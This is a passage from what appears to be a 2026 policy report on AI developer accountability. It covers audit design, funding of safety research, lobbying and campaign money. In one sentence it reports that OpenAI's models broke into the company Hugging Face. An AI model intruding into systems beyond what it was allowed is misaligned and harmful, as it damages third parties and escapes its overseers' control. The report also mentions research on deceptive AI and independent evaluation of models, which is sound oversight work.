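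The economists worked with the regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. They picked about half at random to continue as before. For the rest they changed several things together:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer shop for a lenient one.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
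- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the engineers.

Under the old arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They recorded only 7% of plants as exceeding the limit for airborne particles, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% exceeded it. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied with the limit. In response, plants cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations compared with plants under the old arrangement, a moderate effect equal to about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator.

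The random assignment of plants makes it hard to explain these results by anything except the changed rules. But the researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements. Gujarat's audit market was also badly corrupted to begin with, and a well-known evaluator with a reputation to protect might resist pressure better than a small firm taking a few readings at a chemical plant. The rate of misleading reports found there is therefore a poor guide to how often AI auditors will mislead.

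The design of the reform may carry over to AI better than the numbers. Developers could pay into a common fund, and an outside body could assign auditors from an approved list. CAISI could repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests and compare results. Checking tests this way would be harder than measuring smoke, because AI evaluations lack an agreed instrument and two competent teams can get different answers from the same model. Confidentiality would also be harder to maintain, since every auditor on the list would need access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

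In Gujarat, the law also limited emissions, and auditors reported to a regulator that could punish plants. Honest reports led to cleaner air at least partly because plants expected someone to act on them. The accord sets no limit and provides no regulator, so even an honest AI audit might do no more than inform the board, whose members would decide whether to act.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

An evaluator can examine only what the company provides, and often learns from its employees what to ask for. Ten days after OpenAI signed the accord, it announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both accounts of the dismissals in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026). OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its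 policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, the nonprofit that tests AI models, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

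The public evidence does not show who is right. A developer must be able to protect its secrets, and an employee who carelessly shares them with an evaluator may deserve dismissal even if the evaluator is trustworthy. It is equally possible that the company applied a confidentiality rule strictly because it disliked what the researchers were saying. An independent body with access to the investigation could find out which explanation is correct, but neither the accord nor the testing agreements provide for one.

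The dispute could affect outside testing whichever account is correct. Staff who deal with METR or an auditor now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved such contact, and some will probably share less than they are allowed to. An evaluator who asks why a test is missing from a report may then get a slower, more guarded answer. OpenAI could reduce this risk by stating in advance what its staff may tell an evaluator and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. An auditor negotiating a contract before the end of December would have good reason to ask for both commitments.

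## Company money for safety research

Someone has to invent a test before an auditor can use it to check whether a model has hidden goals or can explain how to make a virus more dangerous. AI developers pay for some of this research at universities and nonprofits, and they do more of it themselves.

### Joint funds

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund in late 2023 through their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum. The fund has over $10 million, some of it from philanthropists such as the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. In December 2025 it awarded over $5 million to 11 groups, including Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models. It chose them from more than 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges*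 describes an earlier project that produced the Virology Capabilities Test, which helps show whether a model could assist someone doing dangerous work with viruses.

The Meridian Institute ran the fund independently at first. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum has managed the fund directly since then. This means the Forum, which is the companies' own association, now distributes money meant partly for independent evaluation of their products.

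The Alignment Project is different because a government body runs it. The UK AI Security Institute launched it in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, or getting AI systems to act as their developers intend. It began with over £15 million from governments, charities and companies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business also contributed computing power, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

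OpenAI and Microsoft joined the UK's international coalition in February 2026. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which had by then passed £27 million. Its headline figures don't give a separate amount for Microsoft. According to The Alignment Project, the first round supported over 60 projects, with grants of up to £1 million each.

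### Grants from single companies and the OpenAI Foundation

Companies also run their own schemes. In December 2023, OpenAI offered $10 million in grants for outside research on controlling very capable AI. Anthropic has a fellowship that pays researchers to spend several months on safety projects, with its staff as mentors. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety* announced a $2 million commitment to research on AI and children.

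The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has pledged far more. In March 2026 it promised to grant $1 billion within a year, Beaty (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants*. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026) on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

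Only part of this money is for AI safety. The foundation also pays for research on diseases such as Alzheimer's and on the future of work. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, leads its programme on "AI resilience", which covers engineered pandemics, cyberattacks, effects on young people and the safety of AI models. Zaremba wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the programme was completing grants worth more than $130 million in mid-2026, but he gave no figure for model safety alone. The foundation also expects to invest $25 billion in AI resilience and disease research "in the years ahead". It has set no deadline, and Zaremba did not say how it would divide the money.

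Nearly all of the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI. A tax filing obtained by The New York Times valued its shares and its rights to further shares at about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). The foundation says its money for model safety will support independent testing. Testers who used such a grant to expose a serious fault in an OpenAI model could reduce the value of their funder's main asset.

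### How large the sums are

These amounts are tiny next to the companies' resources. Alphabet, which owns Google, reported spending about $45 billion on research and development in 2023, the year the AI Safety Fund began. At that rate, it spent as much as the whole fund roughly every two hours.

| Safety funding | Amount | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, all contributors | Over $10 million | Alphabet's research and development in 2023, about $45 billion | 0.02% |
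| OpenAI's grant to the Alignment Project | $7.5 million | The $30 billion or more OpenAI sought from private investors in autumn 2026 | 0.03% |
| OpenAI Foundation's grants in 2025, for all purposes | About $41 million | Its assets at the end of 2025, $167 billion | 0.02% |
| OpenAI Foundation's one-year pledge of March 2026, for all purposes | $1 billion | The same assets | 0.6% |

The comparisons are a little unfair. Alphabet's research budget also pays for phones and driverless cars, and the foundation acquired most of its wealth only in late 2025, in a form it cannot easily spend. A million dollars also funds a lot of research in a university department. So the percentages are better evidence of how much more the companies could afford than of how much research the problem needs.

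Spending inside the companies is probably much larger, but there is no reliable public figure for the industry. American accounting rules require listed companies to report their total research and development costs, but not to separate out safety. OpenAI says it invests "heavily" in alignment and safety research, and Zaremba writes that AI companies devote "substantial resources" to model safety, but neither gives an amount.

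Even a company that wanted to publish its spending on safety research would have to decide what to count. For example, teaching a model to refuse requests for malicious software is safety work, but it also makes the product easier to sell. If the company published its definition, staff numbers and computing power along with the spending figure, outsiders could at least compare one year with the next.

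### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. The company promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years, according to an announcement quoted by Fortune (2024). Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, and researchers often find it harder to get than money.

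Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune that it never received this allocation. It got far less, from an ordinary budget that the company reassessed every quarter. According to reports summarised by Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. The company disbanded the team in May 2024 after Sutskever and Leike resigned. Tech Brew reported that The New Yorker, in April 2026, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

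These accounts rely heavily on unnamed sources. OpenAI has since said that it is keeping the commitment, which it describes as covering safety work in general. But it announced the commitment when it launched one team, and it dedicated the computing power to that team's effort.

One of Fortune's sources also did not know whether the promise meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of capacity by July 2023, the team would get 20 units a year under the first reading and five under the second. The phrase "to date" tied the promise to the capacity OpenAI had secured by then. If its capacity later grew tenfold, 20 units would be 2% of the new total, so a reported percentage means little unless the reader knows which total it refers to.

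Nobody outside OpenAI could check any of this, because the company published neither its total computing power nor the team's use of it. A cash grant to a university is easier to verify, since the university can say whether the money arrived. The people who knew how much computing power the team received worked for OpenAI, and the public heard from them mainly after the team had broken up.

### What sponsorship does to results

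The best evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh et al., 2017), a review for the medical research network Cochrane, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies reported favourable results about a treatment's effectiveness 1.27 times as often as the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of every 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

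The estimate for side effects was too uncertain to show a difference. The sponsored studies did no worse on standard checks of method, and they did better on blinding (hiding from participants or researchers who gets which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often. Lundh and colleagues inferred a bias that the standard checks miss. For example, a company can run a trial that passes those checks and still favour its product by comparing it with too low a dose of a rival drug.

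That finding applies most directly to evaluations of a sponsor's own model, because the sponsor of a drug trial also hopes to sell the product being tested. Much of the research that the Alignment Project supports is more basic, and OpenAI may have no preference about what a mathematician funded by the project finds. In such cases, I would worry less about slanted findings than about which questions get funded.

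AI research does not yet have many similar studies, some with company money and some without, that a reviewer could pool in this way. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) found that, among computer science professors at four leading North American universities whose funding could be traced, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This is evidence that such funding is common, but it does not show whether the funding changed anyone's results.

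### How a funder can influence research

A funder influences research first by choosing the topic. A company might pay for excellent work on making powerful models obey instructions and never fund research on whether it should build them more slowly. An independent panel does not remove this influence, because the panel can choose only among proposals that fit the programme.

Access matters as much as money for anyone who studies unreleased models. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to spend six weeks from early December 2026 inside OpenAI, reviewing the company's own alignment tests. Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the nonprofit accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs, approves the staff who take part, and decides whether to grant requests for further access.

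The agreement also limits what Transluce can publish. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it beforehand and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may be the company's most capable. It can disclose which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. The full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. These are fairly good terms for a voluntary arrangement, but they show that refusing a company's money does not make an evaluator independent of the company.

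Researchers may also be thinking about their next grant, job or invitation. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the scientist Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines an evaluator who receives a well-paid job offer from the company under review and fears losing both the job and future work if his report is critical. Bak-Coleman objects that the independence standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, does not check for recent employment or pending job offers and cannot prevent companies from using future access as leverage. An evaluator may still behave well despite these weaknesses in the rules.

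Charitable funding avoids some of these problems, but much of it comes from the same industry. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, traces the money behind Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's models broke into the company Hugging Face. A $36 million grant from the charitable funder Coefficient Giving funds Redwood. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expected AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. Stan concludes that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Bak-Coleman argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many evaluators share donors and staff with one another and with the industry.

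### The case for company money

Companies can reply that without their support, much of this research would happen too late or not at all. In 2023, few public funders were paying for tests of how much AI could help with virology, and governments often take years to set up a research programme. Developers also know which problems their newest models have, and can supply computing power that most universities cannot afford. This is a strong argument for accepting the money, especially where the research would not otherwise happen.

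Some grants also keep the company away from the decisions, which removes its most direct ways of influencing results. The UK AI Security Institute oversees the choice of projects for the Alignment Project, and OpenAI said its contribution would not affect that choice, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Back UK Alignment Project*. OpenAI board member Zico Kolter sat on the project's advisory board, but so did prominent academics such as Yoshua Bengio. Under OpenAI's grant for research on children, the funded teams control their conclusions and publish negative or inconclusive findings, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026) reports.

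The Alignment Project creates a different difficulty, because OpenAI and Anthropic now support one of the main programmes of the British institute that tests their models. Their contributions go to outside researchers, not to the institute's testers. But if the institute published a harsh evaluation, it might have to find another funder for the next round of grants.

### Paying for scrutiny without controlling it

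Even generous funding with good terms does not make a company accountable. In an ordinary grant, the researcher reports to the company on how the money was spent. The company does not have to explain its conduct to the researcher, who has no power to judge whether it released a model too early. Funding therefore meets none of the six conditions by itself. It can help with one, the power to question and verify, because a forum needs skilled people and good tests to check what a developer tells it.

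Company-funded safety research can provide accountability only if the company gives up control over who does the checking. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with over 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Evaluators also could not be owned by a frontier company or do other significant business with one. But the letter addresses companies that would "rely on" evaluators, so those companies could still pick the evaluators they find easiest to work with.

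The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators. Developers could pay into this body, which would then pay evaluators from a central pool, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors. British banks already finance their conduct regulator through compulsory fees, so a bank that dislikes an investigation cannot withhold its fee.

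A developer could voluntarily sign a five-year contract to pay a fixed sum each year, let an outside body choose both the evaluators and the questions, and guarantee the evaluators access to its internal models. The contract would need to let the evaluators publish their findings, with someone other than the company deciding on redactions, and send the unredacted findings to a public authority. If leaving early carried a serious penalty, the developer would have a contractual duty to submit to questions it had not chosen. The authority would still need powers of its own to attach consequences to its judgement.

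## Briefing and lobbying policymakers

Only lawmakers can give a public authority the power to penalise a developer, and AI companies put a good deal of time and money into talking to lawmakers. This work, most of which people call lobbying, covers three activities. Companies give information, for example about what a new model can do. They argue for policies, such as one national law in place of many state ones. Some companies, or the people who run them, also pay to influence who gets elected. Unlike a donation to a lawmaker's opponent, an accurate account of a model's abilities can help the lawmaker write better rules, whatever the company wants.

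### Testimony and private briefings

In May 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". He may have had good reasons to change his mind, and because both hearings were public, anyone can ask him what they were. Knowingly lying to Congress is a crime, and a committee can subpoena an executive who declines to appear.

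Outsiders learn much less from private briefings. In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held a closed-door forum on AI with Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives. Schumer told reporters afterwards that everyone had raised a hand when he asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI. The public learned very little from this, since the executives could have had quite different roles in mind.

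American lobbying law also separates informing from persuading. It does not count testimony to a committee or written answers to an official's specific questions as lobbying. For contacts that do count, companies must report what they spent, which subjects they raised and which chamber or agency they contacted, but not what they asked for. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) used these filings to report that Anthropic's lobbyists had met members of both chambers and officials at the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury that spring. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models in the same quarter. Some of the meetings were probably about getting those models back on sale, but the filings do not show which.

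### Why an interested briefing informs only in part

In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled advice from someone who knows more than the decision-maker and wants a slightly different decision. In their model, the adviser's statements affect the two parties only through the decision, and the decision-maker cannot check them.

Suppose the risk from a new AI model lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The policymaker wants the strength of regulation to match the risk, so a risk of 0.6 calls for regulation of 0.6. The company always wants regulation 0.1 weaker than that, so it would prefer 0.5. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the regulation it wants and the regulation it gets. Both sides know all this, but only the company knows the actual risk.

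The company cannot credibly report the exact risk. If the policymaker believed such reports, a company facing a risk of 0.6 would report 0.5 and get what it wanted. The policymaker would anticipate this and add 0.1 to every report, the company would then subtract more, and the reports would soon be uninformative.

A vaguer statement can be credible. Let the company say only whether the risk is below or above some value *a*. If it says "below", the policymaker chooses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. If it says "above", the policymaker chooses the middle of the upper range, (1 + *a*)/2. The company will be honest only if, at a risk of exactly *a*, it is indifferent between these two answers. Its preferred regulation, *a* − 0.1, must therefore lie halfway between them:

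*a* − 0.1 = (1 + 2*a*)/4

This gives *a* = 0.7, so the policymaker sets regulation at 0.35 if the company says "below" and 0.85 if it says "above". At a risk of 0.65 the company wants regulation of 0.55, which is closer to 0.35, so it truthfully says "below". At a risk of 0.75 it wants 0.65, which is closer to 0.85, so it truthfully says "above". It cannot credibly be more precise, because the same reasoning makes each range 0.4 narrower than the one below it, and three such ranges do not fit between 0 and 1.

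The briefing still helps. Without it, the policymaker would always choose 0.5, and the average squared error would be 0.083 instead of 0.031. But the company's reassurance covers a much wider range of risk levels than its warning, and some of the remaining errors are dangerous. At a risk of 0.69, for example, the policymaker hears "below" and chooses regulation about half as strong as it should be. If the company wanted regulation weaker by 0.25 or more, nothing it said about the risk would be credible.

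Some companies may want stronger regulation than the policymaker does, perhaps because rules would burden smaller rivals more. If the gap between what the company and the policymaker want is again 0.1, the dividing line moves to 0.3, and a reassurance becomes more precise than a warning. So a policymaker who hears a company warn of catastrophe needs to know what the company would gain from being believed.

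If government scientists can measure the risk themselves, the policymaker can match regulation to it exactly. Verification also helps when the company can prove the true risk but is free to stay silent. A policymaker who assumes the worst about silent companies will regulate them as strictly as possible, so any company with a lower risk does better by showing its evidence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out this argument in 1981. The argument fails when the policymaker cannot tell whether the company has any evidence, because the company can then avoid running a test whose result might be bad. A government with the power to require the test can prevent this.

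In this example, verification also benefits the company. Its average loss falls from 0.041 to 0.010, because regulation is then always slightly stronger than the company wants but never badly wrong. A company might therefore agree to verification before it knows its results and regret it after a bad one, which is a reason to make the agreement hard to leave. In practice, though, policymakers can only guess how far a company's wishes differ from their own.

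### The cryptography briefings

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI gave the US government a warning it could check. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption used online. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The public first heard of the discoveries on 2 December, when federal agencies urged a faster move to post-quantum cryptography, newer methods that should also resist quantum computers. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards.

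This is the strongest case for voluntary briefing. The government learned of an important weakness in an algorithm that it might otherwise have discovered through an attack, and it had time to prepare its advice. The companies also avoided telling criminals where to look. According to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, a December report in The Record, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid after the Americans briefed it. Neither government had to rely on the companies' word, because a mathematician can check such a weakness without trusting the person who found it.

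The companies' interests were also close to the government's, since Anthropic and OpenAI depend on encryption like everyone else and both plan to move their own systems to the new standards by mid-2027. A company's briefing on whether its own model is safe enough to release is harder to rely on, because the company has far more to lose from an honest answer and the government often has no equally decisive way to check it.

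People who were not briefed still know little about the flaws. The companies named no algorithm, and The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that they will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. Official statements on 2 December were hard to reconcile. The National Security Agency called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information, but said jointly with two other federal bodies that there was no immediate and widespread threat. There are good reasons to keep the details secret, but the public has to trust both the companies and the government about how serious the problem is.

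The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). In their statement, the companies announced no pause. They defended the testing, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act and that "American labs are not the only research labs". This is a serious argument, since a pause in California would not stop research in other countries. The companies may have privately agreed to some limits. But if they declined, they have not publicly explained why, and nobody has pointed to a rule that required them to agree.

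### What companies spend on lobbying

The federal lobbying totals include work on subjects other than AI, especially at the largest companies.

| Company | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | $13.1 million |
| Amazon | $17.9 million | $8.8 million |
| Google | $13.1 million (Alphabet) | $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | $9.4 million | $5.3 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $3.5 million |
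| OpenAI | About $1.2 million, first half only | $2.2 million |

The 2025 totals for the four largest spenders come from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which cites Bloomberg. OpenAI's 2026 figure comes from digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The rest of the 2026 column mostly combines Axios' July report with its *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Amazon's second-quarter figure comes from Quartz (2026), and Microsoft's first-quarter figure comes from the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group.

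Anthropic and OpenAI spend much less on lobbying than the older technology companies but are catching up. Anthropic's spending rose from $360,000 in the first quarter of 2025 to $1.6 million in the same quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in that quarter.

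These figures can overstate or understate lobbying on frontier AI. Meta's lobbyists also work on child safety, privacy and energy, so much of its total has little to do with frontier AI. Federal filings also leave out lobbying in state capitals such as Sacramento, where legislators have written some of the most important AI laws. Nor do the filings show which side a company took. Anthropic lists AI safety standards among its subjects, but it would have to list them whether it wanted them stronger or weaker.

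### Calls for regulation and positions on bills

A company's position on a specific bill reveals more than a general call for regulation, which doesn't commit the company to anything. California's SB 1047 would have required safety plans for the largest models and let the state sue developers over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, but a year later he signed SB 53, a milder transparency law. In Europe, developers had to decide in 2025 whether to sign a code of practice for complying with the AI Act.

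| Company | General call for regulation | SB 1047 | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman asked for licensing in 2023 | Opposed | Did not endorse; asked California to accept compliance with federal or EU rules | Signed |
| Anthropic | Asks for mandatory testing and penalties | Sought changes, then cautiously favourable | Endorsed | Signed |
| Google | Sundar Pichai wrote in 2020 that AI is too important not to regulate | Opposed | Trade groups it belongs to objected | Signed, with reservations |
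| Meta | Zuckerberg told senators in 2023 that government is ultimately responsible for balancing the interests at stake | Opposed | Called it a positive step once signed | Refused |
| xAI | Musk has long called for a "referee" | Musk supported it | No public endorsement | Signed only the safety and security chapter |

OpenAI shows the widest gap between general calls for regulation and positions on particular laws. In 2022 it lobbied European officials to keep general-purpose models such as GPT-3 out of the AI Act's high-risk category, according to documents TIME published in 2023 while Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. The company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should regulate the risks it addressed. That view is reasonable, and a company can sincerely want regulation while opposing a particular bill.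 But Congress had no comparable law ready, so defeating the state bill left developers without a binding rule.

Anthropic's record is closer to its public statements, though it first asked for SB 1047 to be weakened. In July 2024 it proposed narrowing the state's power to act before any harm had occurred and dropping a planned new agency. After legislators adopted many of its suggestions, Dario Amodei wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company has since gone further, calling for governments to be able to check companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and eventually block the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026).

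Musk's support for SB 1047 went against the apparent interest of his company, xAI, which the bill would have covered. His critics pointed out that the bill would also have burdened competitors who were ahead of xAI at the time. Meta has fairly consistently opposed stricter rules. When it refused to sign the European code, its policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act.

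### Money for election campaigns

Campaign finance records show that the AI industry is divided over regulation. Two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates, opposed each other in the 2026 congressional elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safeguards, described a less divided industry when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

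| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation, and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Largest known backers | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million together | Anthropic, $40 million to the parent nonprofit |
| Says it has raised | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
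| Spent on races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, from the writer Molly White's tracker, gives that network's spending and the Brockmans' donations. The groups reported their own fundraising totals, which come from Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Public First's spending figure combines its Democratic and Republican arms up to 1 December, as recorded in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* and its page on the *Defending Our Values PAC*. Meta backs its own, separate super PACs, according to Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026).

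Anthropic's $40 million is more than eleven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026. The company barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence elections. But a group that receives millions for public education can spend more of its other donors' money on candidates, so the restriction limits less than it seems to. Amodei and several Anthropic employees also gave directly to one of the network's super PACs, as did a few people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

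The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the state's RAISE Act. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against him in the Democratic primary. The other network spent $13.2 million supporting him, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

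In an accountability relationship, the forum can bring about consequences for the actor. Here, people with a financial stake in AI companies tried to end the career of a legislator who had written rules for those companies. They had a legal right to do so, and voters decided the outcome. But other legislators could reasonably conclude that regulating AI companies puts their own careers at risk. The $13.2 million in support shows that regulating them can also bring rewards, which creates a different problem if lawmakers come to depend on one company's allies to protect them from another's.

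The money seems to have won few seats by itself. Leading the Future's largest bet on a competitive general election, a Senate race in South Carolina, failed. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found in late October that only 5% of direct AI super PAC spending had gone to contested general election races. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But election results don't show how many lawmakers decided against proposing a bill after watching the Bores race.

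Both networks also make their money hard to trace. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises an analysis by The Intercept. A watchdog alleges that this broke disclosure rules. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised Public First's parent nonprofit for passing money to super PACs without naming most of its donors. The group is poorly placed to defend this because it campaigns for transparency from AI companies.

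### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulators or lawmakers come to serve the industry they oversee. Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about it for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* The experts mainly feared that industry influence would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that favours some goals too heavily over others.

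Fifteen of the 17 experts mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies influence which problems policymakers take up and how they understand them. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes ordinary lobbying. Ten described the capture of academic research, and nine described information management, such as controlling what policymakers learn. Seven said that policymakers may defer to company experts because of their status, and seven mentioned influence over the media. Paid lobbying is therefore only part of the influence these experts described, and a friendly technical briefing can influence policymakers through several of the other channels at once.

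The study is good evidence of what experts worry about and how they think influence works, but it does not establish that industry changed any particular rule. Its 17 interviewees cannot represent the whole field. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so the study probably understates the role of election money.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, explains that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few companies hold most of the resources, and those companies know much more than their regulators. Policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to experts, who often work for the companies. The paper also warns that lawmakers who rush to protect the public may expose it to capture. The captured policy could be a strict law that suits the largest companies, which differs from what most of Wei's experts feared.

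In October 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser, called Anthropic's warnings part of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company with thousands of staff can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small one. But it applies poorly to a law like SB 53, whose main duties fall only on large developers. It would apply better to a licensing system that required every new entrant to hire a team of lawyers.

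In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use technical safeguards and evaluations to avoid or shape regulation. For example, a developer might persuade lawmakers that its voluntary tests already deal with a risk, and they might then write those tests into law or choose not to legislate. The American record partly fits this pattern, since CSIS found that state bills tended to pass when they mirrored existing industry practice. But legislators may also copy a practice because it works, so similarity alone does not prove capture.

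Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society, funding it independently of industry, and strengthening ethics rules. More expertise would also help with the problem in Crawford and Sobel's model, because a policymaker with competent staff can check more of what a company says. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and it could hardly have found people with as much experience elsewhere. Some of them may hope to go back, however. A waiting period before they could join a company whose models they had tested would reduce the temptation to go easy on it.

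## Consequences that do not depend on law

Bovens counts bad publicity among the consequences that complete an accountability relationship, and a developer that has broken no law can still lose customers, staff, investors or government work because of its conduct. On the loose reading of the duty to report, the prospect of these losses can create that duty, but only if the people able to impose them know what the company has done and are willing to act.

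### Who imposes the penalties

| Penalty | Who imposes it | What they must know | Evidence that it changed an AI company's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged reputation | Journalists, experts, the public | What the company promised and what it did | Google gave up AI for weapons in 2018, then dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| Lost customers | Businesses and individual users | How products differ in safety | Mainly companies' own accounts |
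| Lost staff | Employees and recruits | How the company makes decisions internally | Some, on the pace of development |
| Lost investment | Shareholders and lenders | How a safety failure would affect profits | None visible in Anthropic's share sale |
| Lost government work | Officials who buy AI models | Whether the company accepts their terms | Unclear, and the terms may not concern safety |
| Threat of a new law | Legislators | Whether voluntary effort is adequate | Indirect |

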